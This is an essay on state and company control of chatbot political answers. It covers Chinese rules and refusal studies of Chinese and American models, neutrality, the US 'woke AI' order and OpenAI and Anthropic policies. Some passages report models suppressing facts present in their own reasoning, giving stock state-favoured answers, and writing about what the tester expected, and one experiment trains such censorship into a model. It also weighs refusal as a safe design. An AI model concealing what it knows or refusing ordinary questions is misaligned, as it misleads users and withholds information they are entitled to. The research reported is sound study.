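Explaining the Measures to journalists, the government said that generative AI had created economic opportunities but had also spread false information, violated privacy, put data at risk and produced discrimination. It also said it wanted to apply existing laws, protect national security and the public interest, and encourage the industry, which it promised to regulate in a tolerant and cautious way. In *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, Gong (2023) stresses fraud and harm to individual rights.

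Many of the rules do address these problems. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a campaign against false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The authorities removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content. The regulator said chatbot services, including Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, had tightened their review of training data and output. A Chinese parent whose child uses a chatbot benefits from some of this, as an American parent would.

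Pan and Xu see the Measures as an extension of China's existing censorship. For years the government has made internet companies remove forbidden posts and has punished those that didn't. It now treats AI companies the same way. Pan and Xu acknowledge that the Measures also protect privacy and safety, as emerging rules elsewhere do.

Both accounts accurately describe different parts of the same document, but the government's reasons support some parts much better than others. Fraud is a good reason to ban fake videos of a person's boss asking for money. The government's only reasons for stopping a chatbot from explaining who Liu Xiaobo was are national security and the public interest, and it doesn't explain how an accurate biography of a Nobel Peace Prize winner would damage either.

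### Refusals by Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu tested how models behave under these rules. They chose four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the others in 2023, so all are now old.

The researchers wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, although they could not always get that many from Ernie Bot.

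In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models' rates ranged from 0 to 2.8 percent.

These differences could have causes other than regulation. Chinese models learn from a Chinese internet that is already censored, so they might lack the information needed to answer. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. Most models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if the Chinese text were the cause, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Censorship of the Chinese internet is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Missing knowledge could still be a cause, though, because a company that filters a dissident's name out of all its training data will create the same gap in both languages.

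Chinese models might also refuse more because they are technically weaker or because their customers want something different. Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can read about, such as top leaders and regulations. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. A weak model should struggle with both kinds of question, so this is good evidence that political sensitivity matters. Pan and Xu chose the 30 questions partly by their own judgment, but also checked that the subjects appeared on Baidu's censored search engine.

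ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu call this suggestive, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and one model is too little evidence to establish the Measures' effect.

The researchers stress that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They compared finished models that differ in many ways, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would be like without the Measures. Still, the regulator demands these restrictions, audits companies for compliance and boasts of the results, so it would be surprising if regulation had no effect.

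### Omissions and official wording

Users can tell that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but other forms of censorship are harder to notice. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model's answer left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and included the claim that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law." Another model's answer falsely described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

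About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the OpenAI models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, no worse than for the American models. The Chinese models therefore differed from the American ones much more clearly in how often they refused to answer than in how often they were wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals and omissions in 14 models' descriptions, in six languages, of 2,371 political figures. They counted an omission when a model left out a fact, such as a crime, that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. Baidu's model rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often omitted such facts about them. The finding about omissions is fragile because the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China.

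Two Russian models also refused, most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more than the other American models, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues call all of this censorship, whether or not anyone intended it. This section uses the word only for refusals that a government required, and the study offers no evidence that any government required Gemini's. The software that sorted the answers also misclassified some as refusals, including one in which Gemini reasonably explained that there are two famous people called Michael Collins.

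DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes it easier to see what the answer leaves out. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Only 12 produced an error message or a blank reply. In 72 other cases, or about 11 percent, the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the Nobel Prize in Physics and the riot at the US Capitol.

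An answer can describe a protest without using the word, so a missing keyword doesn't always mean the subject was left out. But Qiu and colleagues read the 72 answers and found that most concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Earlier research they cite found that censors on Chinese social media tend to tolerate criticism but suppress posts that might mobilise people.

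Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the answers R1 would have given if it had followed its reasoning. They gave that reasoning to another DeepSeek model, asked it for a reply, and compared its answers with R1's. R1's answers used words such as "transparency" and "oversight" less often. On general topics, they used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which Qiu and colleagues note are among the 500 most common words in the *People's Daily*. This is weak evidence of propaganda, since "innovation" is also common in company brochures and the two models may simply write differently.

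Qiu and colleagues reported a much lower refusal rate for R1 than the 36 percent that Pan and Xu reported for DeepSeek, but the two studies asked different questions and defined refusals differently. Pan and Xu included short replies in which the model apologised or said it couldn't answer, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks. The figures therefore don't show that DeepSeek became more open.

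### Differences between Chinese models

Models built under the same law still differ. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. For 97.3 percent of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It openly refused the rest.

They then gave the same prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which they ran on their own equipment. It clearly refused only 13 of them, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, gave a stock answer or refusal to about 13 percent of the prompts.

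The comparison makes R1 look worse than a neutral set of questions would, because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored. A set chosen for the failures of Alibaba's QwQ might have made QwQ look worse. The 13 cases also include only clear refusals, so QwQ may have given the official position in some of its other 10,017 answers. Even so, two leading Chinese companies released models that behaved very differently on the same sensitive subjects.

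One reason may be that companies can censor at different points. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ was much stricter on its official website than when they ran it themselves. Alibaba seems to have put most of its restrictions outside the model, while DeepSeek trained many of them into R1, so they remain when someone downloads it. Either approach might satisfy a regulator who tests the public service, but they affect users abroad very differently.

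### Chinese models in late 2026

Refusal has since become less common. In October 2026, Ozerov, who works for the testing company Vals AI, asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. They often endorsed the government's position instead, and sometimes criticised it.

This is roughly what one would expect from companies preparing for the national standard, which limits refusals and penalises answers that harm the nation's image. But the standard may not be the cause, because customers dislike chatbots that won't answer, and better models can handle a delicate question without refusing it.

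Asking in simplified Chinese made most models' answers more favourable to China than asking in English, Russian or Spanish. American models changed in the same direction, but much less than Chinese ones. Answers also depended on the setting described in the system prompt. Chinese models typically became less favourable to China, and refused less often, when Ozerov tested them as coding agents instead of ordinary chatbots.

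Some of these results depend on how he worded the questions. When he required a yes or no, the answers sometimes changed substantially, and models more often wrote about what response the tester expected. He also counted an answer as leaning towards China whenever it agreed with an official position. Some official positions are true, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that a model has misled anyone.

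Official Chinese wording also appeared in routine work that had little to do with politics. In some tasks, models including OpenAI's newest image model used terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. No Chinese regulator approves OpenAI's models, so the image model more likely picked up the wording from its training data. Waight and colleagues found that state media text can influence American models in a similar way. A model's use of a Chinese ministry's phrase is therefore not enough to show that the model is censored.

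### A value, a rule or a gap in knowledge

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a 2019 strike at a Chinese shoe factory, and it replies that Chinese workers enjoy broad legal protection. The user can't tell from the reply why the chatbot gave it. The model's training data may not have covered the strike. The data may have covered it, but the model may follow a rule against discussing it. Or the model may have been trained to put public order above workers' grievances and to select facts accordingly.

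A gap in knowledge is the easiest of these to rule out, because the facts missing from a model's answer may appear in its reasoning. Before one of QwQ's 13 refusals, its reasoning covered the student protests of 1989, martial law, the crackdown of June 3–4 and the dispute over the number of deaths. The reasoning then included the line "I can't discuss politically sensitive topics," and QwQ declined to summarise the events. R1's 72 evasive answers are similar, though reasoning that only repeats the topic's name is weaker evidence of knowledge.

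It is hard to prove that a model's wrong answer results from censorship. If a model calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, its training data may have contained almost nothing about him, or it may have been trained to give any answer except the true one. Pan and Xu concede that sparse data can cause wrong answers. They also count short replies of "I do not know" as refusals, though these may occasionally reflect a real lack of information. Repeating the question helps to distinguish the two causes, because a model that lacks the information will probably give different wrong answers, while a trained rule tends to produce the same reply each time. Noels and colleagues point out that it is also suspicious when a model that usually invents facts about obscure people says it has no information about a particular politician.

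If the model has the knowledge, the next step is to find out whether the restriction is in the model itself or in a separate filter. An error message, or the same paragraph word for word in reply to different questions, suggests a filter. So does a difference between the answers on a company's website and those from the same model on a private computer. Naseh and colleagues detected the extra restrictions on QwQ this way. A long answer that disappears after a few seconds, like the one DeepSeek's chatbot gave about Taiwan, is among the clearest evidence of a filter. If a downloaded model still refuses without a filter, the restriction must come from its training.

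A rule learned in training is much harder to tell apart from a value. A model should apply a value fairly consistently, including to cases it wasn't trained on, while a learned rule should be narrower and more mechanical. R1's censorship looks like a rule, because on certain subjects the model drops its usual reasoning and gives a stock answer. Naseh and colleagues also translated the 10,030 English prompts, and R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. Some drop was inevitable, since they had selected the prompts because R1 censored them in English, but a real conviction about Taiwan should not depend so much on whether the user writes in Chinese or Farsi.

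R1 also summarised and translated censored articles without any sign of censorship, although it would not discuss such subjects when asked directly. This suggests that R1 had learned to avoid answering a certain kind of question, but not to treat the information itself as harmful. It doesn't show that R1 could have supplied the facts itself, because they were in the articles.

The changes Ozerov saw when he altered the supposed employer also suggest something shallower than a belief in the Chinese government. But the same changes could come from a value, such as respecting the customs of wherever the model works. People who speak differently to their boss and their friends don't necessarily lack values. QwQ's written reasoning mentioned a prohibition, not a belief that the protesters were wrong, but this doesn't settle the question either, because models don't always write down what determines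 their answers.

A rule can also become something more like a value when a model extends it to subjects it was not trained to censor. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning problems and 30 questions about Taiwan paired with R1's censored answers. The trained model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. It also began to censor its answers on sensitive subjects that the 30 examples had not covered.

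The national standard could have a similar effect, because it requires companies to act at several stages. Filtering the training data leaves gaps in what a model knows, so a Chinese model may not mention an event because it never learned of it. Training on test questions teaches the model rules about what not to mention, so it may also avoid events it knows about. These rules may spread to subjects that nobody tested.

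The evidence suggests that most outright refusals reflect a rule rather than a value. The refusals concentrate on subjects that Chinese censors care about, and the model's reasoning sometimes contains the facts missing from its answer. Fluent answers that endorse the government's position are now more common than refusals, and their cause is less clear. To find out whether a model has adopted the state's values, researchers would have to test it on cases that no regulator has thought of. Bladon and Bent ran a test of this kind using invented countries, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured the one with the Chinese-sounding name.

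## Whether a model can be neutral between national values

A model that favoured no nation's values could perhaps serve people in every nation. Companies and governments say they want something like this. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective, and an American presidential order requires federal agencies to buy only "neutral, nonpartisan tools." But "neutral" has at least four meanings, and a model that is neutral in one sense is often partisan in another.

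### Four kinds of neutrality

A model can try to be neutral between national values by saying nothing about a dispute, giving each side equal space, following the evidence even if one side comes out badly, or giving answers that people with opposed views accept as fair.

A 15-year-old might ask a chatbot which country the Falkland Islands belong to. They are a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims and calls the Malvinas. Britain expelled an Argentine garrison in 1833 and has governed the islands ever since, except for about ten weeks in 1982, when Argentina occupied them. In a 2013 referendum, all but three of about 1,500 valid votes were for remaining a British territory. Argentina argues that it inherited the islands from Spain, and that a vote by a population Britain planted there can't remove its title.

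If the chatbot says nothing, it offends nobody, but the student doesn't learn that there was a war. Silence also suits Britain better, because Britain has the islands and things stay as they are if nobody discusses the question.

If the chatbot gives each side equal space, it writes one paragraph for Britain and one for Argentina, but its developer must first decide who the sides are. The islanders could reasonably ask for their own paragraph, and then two of the three would favour British rule. Equal space also makes good and bad arguments look alike. If the Argentine paragraph included the claim that most islanders secretly want to be Argentine, a rule about length would give the chatbot no reason to remove it.

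A chatbot that follows the evidence will say that Britain governs the Falkland Islands, that the islanders voted overwhelmingly in 2013 to remain a British territory, and that Britain forced out an Argentine garrison in 1833. But evidence cannot show whether the islanders' wishes should outweigh an older claim to the land, so the chatbot must either leave that question unanswered or present a value judgment as fact. The order of the facts also matters, because an answer that starts with the 2013 vote sounds more British than one that starts with the events of 1833.

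The developer could look for an answer that both sides accept by showing drafts to people in Britain and Argentina and keeping the ones that most readers in each country call fair. The chosen answer would probably use both names, as the United Nations does, and describe both claims. This approach may be the most useful of the four for a company with customers in both countries. But readers may accept an answer because it omits facts that embarrass them, so a draft that mentioned both the garrison and the referendum might do worse than one that mentioned neither. Some readers would reject any answer that treats the matter as open, because Argentina's constitution declares the islands Argentine.

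All four have trouble with a request that forces a choice. If a teacher wants a map with room for only one label, the chatbot can't fit two, and a blank label is no use to her.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Buyl and colleagues, who compared models' descriptions of political figures, decline to say which models are neutral. They cite philosophers who think ideological neutrality is ill-posed, especially Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe argues that political conflicts are often between values that no impartial standpoint can reconcile, so calling a position neutral promotes one side. She prefers "agonistic pluralism," a democracy in which rival ideologies compete openly. Buyl and colleagues infer that the differences between models may be healthy. They want regulators to require openness about design choices and prevent a few companies from dominating, rather than enforce neutrality, because a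 government could easily abuse such a vague standard.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) also argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, held by moderates. They argue that inaction favours the stronger side, which in international conflicts is often the stronger nation. They add that nobody can fully check whether an answer is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden.

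The point about inaction fits the Falklands well, but the point about moderates is weaker. It shows that a model with moderate views still has a position, but a chatbot that accurately reports two claims to the islands hasn't adopted a third position. The difficulty of checking neutrality seems too broad an objection, since people judge whether referees and judges are impartial despite the same uncertainty.

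Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An answer that states Argentina's claim in terms an Argentine diplomat would recognise is more neutral than one that calls it a pretext, even if neither is perfectly neutral. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality and rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five. Refusal, for example, is safe, clear and fair but not useful. Presenting every reasonable view is useful and fair but harder to follow, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

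Two of the eight pull in opposite directions when the users live in different countries. Under "uniform neutrality," the answer doesn't depend on who asks:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

where M is the model's answer, x is the question, and K and L are facts about two users, such as their countries. A student in London and a student in Buenos Aires would read the same account of the islands. Under "reflective neutrality," each user gets a model that shares his own leaning, so the two students would read opposite accounts. Fisher and colleagues rate this as useful and clear, but neither safe nor fair. A national version of a chatbot could work in a similar way for a whole country, except that a company or a government would choose the leaning for everyone there.

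Fisher and colleagues' "neutrality through diversity" is closest to Mouffe's ideal. It requires only that the models in use differ enough from one another. This probably works better within a democracy than between nations. Parties in a democracy compete for the same voters, who hear several of them, while someone in a country that permits only approved models may hear only one side. Even where every model is available, people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, so each user could hear a single opinion even in a very diverse market.

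### Tests that need a standpoint

Researchers who test models for bias have to decide what an unbiased answer would be. Vals AI, which tested Chinese models in October 2026, judged whether descriptions were favourable "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective." It was right to state its standpoint, because a tester in Beijing could grade the same answers from a different one and report that the models Vals AI found balanced were hostile to China.

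The choice of standard can change the result even within one country. Barmettler, who had models vote on past Swiss referendums, also compared their votes with the outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sided with the winners 98 percent of the time and Grok 60 percent. If neutrality means agreeing with the voters, GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly neutral. But it also matched 92 percent of the close results, so it may have learned some of them in training. A model that met this standard everywhere would also have to take different political positions in different countries.

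商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned towards purely left-wing arguments almost every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-wing views 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent, but never only right-wing views. Scores like these are a good measure of whether a model gives each side equal space, but they can't show whether it followed the evidence, because one side may have the better argument on some of the issues.

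### The American order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed that July, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking," which means they answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is neutrality in the sense of following the evidence. Models must also show "ideological neutrality," which means they don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A company can meet that requirement by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, so the order tolerates some slant if the company is open about it.

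Some of the order's complaints are about accuracy, such as its example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. But DEI is the only dogma it names, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of DEI. How far these explain differences between groups is partly an empirical question. By classifying them as dogma, the government has answered part of that question in advance for models that are supposed to be truth-seeking. Brookings, a Washington research institute, published a commentary that raises the question of what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice.

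The order also concerns American disputes and does not require neutrality between nations. When Trump signed it, he said that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, "and neither do other countries," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order offers no evidence for his claim about other countries.

In December 2025, the government's budget director explained how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to write both conditions into their contracts and give staff a way to report answers that violate them. Its version of the neutrality condition leaves out "such as DEI," which makes the condition more even-handed as written. Agencies that want a closer look can ask for a model's system prompts, the results of bias tests,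 and any changes the company made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. That last request could reveal Chinese censorship, but it doesn't cover changes a company made to satisfy the US government.

Hickok (2026) objected in the legal publication *Lawfare* that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

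Agencies now apply the order unevenly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, put the order's "unbiased AI principles" into a draft contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). 商傳媒 reported that a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI argued that language models produce probable answers and can't guarantee true ones.

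The GSA largely gave way in its final clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Companies must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a departure from the agency's normal regulations. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

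The Pentagon has kept closer to the original. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memorandum that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies template contract language for enforcing the principles. A company that sells the same model to both buyers may therefore have to meet two different federal standards of neutrality.

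### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI tries to avoid taking sides by ranking instructions. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that its models follow the company's rules first, then those of businesses that build on the model, then the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained its models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The ranking leaves many moral choices to users, but OpenAI still makes some of them because its own rules come first.

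OpenAI has also published research on political bias in ChatGPT, which it wants to have no bias "in any direction." The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that the research never defines bias. The research measures whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. A model could do well on all of these measures by not stating its views and giving each side equal space.

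Under Anthropic's default of "professional reticence", Claude would probably describe the British and Argentine claims to the Falklands without endorsing either. Many people in London and Buenos Aires could accept that, though a strongly patriotic reader in either city might call it cowardly.

These principles are harder to apply to local versions. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI says governments want AI systems they can build with the company, "not just systems translated into their language." Estonian students need to know what their exams cover, and helping them is not obviously partisan.

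Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes a more political plan, a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local dialect and might have content restrictions. OpenAI was discussing it with G42, a conglomerate whose chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. One person who worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. The global version would stay available, but OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

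In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises to be open when it changes ChatGPT's behaviour significantly, including "due to local laws," and especially where the change could affect fundamental human rights. This would tell an Emirati user that information is missing, which a fluent answer in official language would not, but it wouldn't give him that information. OpenAI describes its international work as spreading "democratic AI," and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports plenty of disagreement about what that phrase means. A chatbot that followed a monarchy's political line would not easily fit any of the usual definitions.

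### Grok and Teuken

Companies also steer models for their own reasons. After an unauthorised change in May 2025 made Grok bring up South African racial politics, xAI began publishing its system prompts. In July the company openly instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. The company later blamed a separate software update, so the published instruction may not have been the main cause. A published prompt shows what a company asked for, but not everything that affects what the model writes.

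Teuken, a German model, was deliberately built to reflect European values, an aim its developers stated in advance. In Buyl and colleagues' results, its French and Spanish answers stood out as progressive and also tended to favour free markets and a world with several centres of power. That is one recognisable version of European values, and the European Union's institutions might like it. But many voters in Europe prefer parties much closer to conservative nationalism, so a model could match official European doctrine and still be far from what those voters think.

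Teuken's developers say it is meant to reflect European values and don't present it as neutral between cultures. Of Fisher and colleagues' eight approximations of neutrality, this comes closest to "system transparency," in which a developer describes a model's leaning so that users can allow for it. The stated aim gives users a general idea of what to expect, but "European values" is too vague for them to predict particular answers.

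### Whether company policy is like state censorship

All these developers and governments influence a model's answers about politics. Their restrictions differ in who can compel them, what outsiders can see, how many people they affect and what a dissatisfied user can do.

| | Compulsion | Disclosure | Scope | Ways to contest or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules | The state can punish companies that disobey | The state publishes the rules and pass marks | Public services in mainland China | Few, since every lawful service follows the same rules |
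| The US order | The state can refuse to buy | The order and guidance are public | Models that federal agencies buy | Anyone can use another model outside government work |
| The planned Emirati ChatGPT | Emirati law, and perhaps the agreement with G42 | OpenAI promises openness about significant changes | Users in the Emirates | The global version, within limits set by Emirati law |
| Grok | None | xAI began publishing prompts in May 2025 | Grok's users everywhere | Users can criticise xAI or switch |
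| Teuken | None | Its makers state their aim | People who choose it | Users can switch |

The best argument for treating company policy and censorship alike is that they can harm the reader in the same way. A student who gets a slanted history of the Falklands is equally misinformed whether a ministry or a company slanted it, and in both cases she can't see what is missing. The largest AI companies also have more users than most countries have people. And companies aren't always more open about their rules than governments are, since Beijing published its rules in 2023 and xAI published Grok's prompts only after a scandal.

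A government can also pressure companies without passing a law about content. A company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about military uses, not political answers, but other companies that sell to the government will have noticed the possible consequences of refusing.

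The best argument against equating American and Chinese control of models is that bad answers are easier to expose and avoid in the United States. When Grok praised Hitler, journalists reported it, rivals could profit from it, and users could switch to another chatbot. An American company that ignores the order on woke AI can still sell to the public, while a Chinese company that ignores the Interim Measures can't lawfully offer the public a chatbot. Chinese users who switch from one approved service to another find similar gaps. Chinese censors also restrict public discussion of censorship, so fewer people learn that the answers need correcting.

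The case against calling a chatbot's slant censorship is stronger where people can choose another chatbot. A slanted chatbot is then like a partisan newspaper, which may mislead its readers badly but can't stop them from buying another. The comparison is weaker when a school or an employer picks the model, because a pupil or a federal clerk may have only one chatbot at hand. It fails when a government requires the slant. If OpenAI removes an answer because Emirati law prohibits it, that is state censorship in the sense used here, even though an American company carries it out.

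## Whether humanity has one set of interests

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Sceptics think such promises are empty. They argue that an AI system can be aligned to humanity's interests only if humanity has a definite set of interests, but people's values conflict and nobody has the authority to settle the conflict for everyone. They conclude that no such set exists, and that a company claiming to serve it actually serves the interests of particular people.

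### The sceptics

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Chinese technology company Tencent's research institute, calls value alignment a "pseudo-concept." He argues that humanity is not a single subject, since no one has been elected to speak for it. When a company writes that its model should be fair, it must decide whether fairness means following the same procedure for everyone or giving everyone a similar share. Wang calls this "value ghostwriting" because, he says, a few companies on the American West Coast write values on behalf of people who know almost nothing about what was written. Zilan Qian, who published an English translation of Wang's essay, agrees that humanity is not a single subject but thinks Wang is too harsh on alignment researchers.

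Wang wants to replace alignment with deliberation, in which everyone with a stake takes part and keeps revising the target. He also wants any document that claims to represent human values to name its drafters. Anthropic already names the main writers of Claude's constitution, but that doesn't give them a mandate from anybody. His complaint also applies to the Chinese officials who require models to uphold core socialist values, since they too write on behalf of people who did not choose them.

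LaCroix, who asks for whom a system is aligned and at what cost, thinks institutions will have to keep negotiating the answer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the difficulty into three problems:

- The normative problem is to decide what the target should be, since people disagree.
- The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. For example, an AI system might help a drug company improve the way a protein binds. That seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding.
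- The dynamic problem is that the target moves, and AI systems may move it themselves. People who use them every day may come to accept machines making decisions that they once kept for themselves. A developer who then surveyed the public would find that its system matched public values rather well.

The dynamic problem is less serious for basic interests than for values. People still need water as they always have, even though opinions about sexuality have changed greatly within a few decades. The epistemic problem is just as serious for interests, because the question about the protein concerns harm to people, whatever their values.

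Alignment researchers seldom say whose values they mean. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024, chosen largely by citation count. They found that 91 percent named no specific group whose values a system should follow, and 79 percent neither defined nor described values. In one of the papers, OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their method had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers."

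The 91 percent figure is approximate. Smart and colleagues' readers agreed about 80 percent of the time on whether a paper stated whose values it used, but they would often have agreed by chance because most papers got the same answer. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored only 0.22. The sample also started from four papers about training AI on human feedback and followed citations to them, so it contains many papers about that method.

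A researcher who names no group doesn't necessarily believe that everyone has the same values. They may be studying how to align an AI system to any given set of values, which doesn't require deciding whose values to use. The survey supports Wang's complaint that the field neglects the question of whose values to use, but not his view that the question has no answer.

### Berlin and Schmitt

The sceptics draw on an argument that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 lecture at Oxford. He argued that people pursue many different goals, that these are "in perpetual rivalry with one another," and that some of them are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose a mother is hiding her son, who has deserted from the army during a war she thinks is just. Her son and her country both have a claim on her loyalty, but she has no common scale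 for weighing the two claims.

Berlin thought that even wholly good and rational people with perfectly clear ideas would have to choose between conflicting values, so education would not remove the need to choose. He also thought the belief in a final harmony of all values was dangerous, because people who hold it can justify any sacrifice that brings the harmony closer.

But Berlin thought that people do have things in common. He wrote that their choices depend on moral categories that hold over large stretches of time and space and are "part of what makes them human." He also observed that people who protest against censorship assume that human beings fundamentally need what the censor forbids. His argument counts against a single formula that ranks all good things, but not against a list of things that everyone needs.

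The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, attacked the idea that anyone can speak for humanity. In *The Concept of the Political*, published in 1932, he argued that politics depends on the distinction between friend and enemy, and that humanity has no enemy, "at least not on this planet." He thought a state that fights in the name of humanity is only using a universal word against another state. Adapting a saying of the French anarchist Proudhon, he wrote that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat." Such language can also make a war crueller, because a state that identifies itself with humanity can treat its enemy as less than human.

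Schmitt's warning applies to AI companies and governments in any country. A government that declares its own AI serves humanity and its rival's serves only a regime gives itself an excuse to sabotage the rival's systems. But the misuse he described doesn't show that the idea of humanity is worthless. People can also share a danger without sharing an enemy, as in an earthquake.

### Conflicting values and conflicting interests

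Even if people's values conflict as deeply as Berlin thought, their interests may conflict less. A monarchist and a communist with the same infection both have an interest in recovering, and the same antibiotic can cure them both.

Some conflicts between values are also shallower than they look. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, recommend a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found similar types of value around the world, such as achievement and benevolence. According to this theory, people differ mainly in which values they put first. Tzeng and Dignum concede that the types may be less universal than the theory claims.

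Other disagreements are about facts. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. It also observes that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Still, it predicts only very limited moral agreement in the future.

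The fact that people everywhere want health and wealth may not show that humanity has one set of interests, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Two opposing generals both want healthy soldiers, but they want them in order to defeat each other. Agreement about means can still be valuable, since both generals would lose if a volcanic winter killed their crops. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that an AI system could infer that people want to avoid a catastrophe nobody has mentioned, because the catastrophe would destroy things they care about more fundamentally.

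People's interests can also conflict even when they are of the same kind. Suppose two patients each have an interest in surviving, but both need a kidney transplant and the hospital has only one kidney. "Everyone has an interest in survival" can mean that each person has an interest in his own survival, or that some single outcome would let everyone survive. Only the second would give an AI system a single goal that serves everyone. There would be such an outcome for the two patients if the hospital had two kidneys, but there is none when it has only one.

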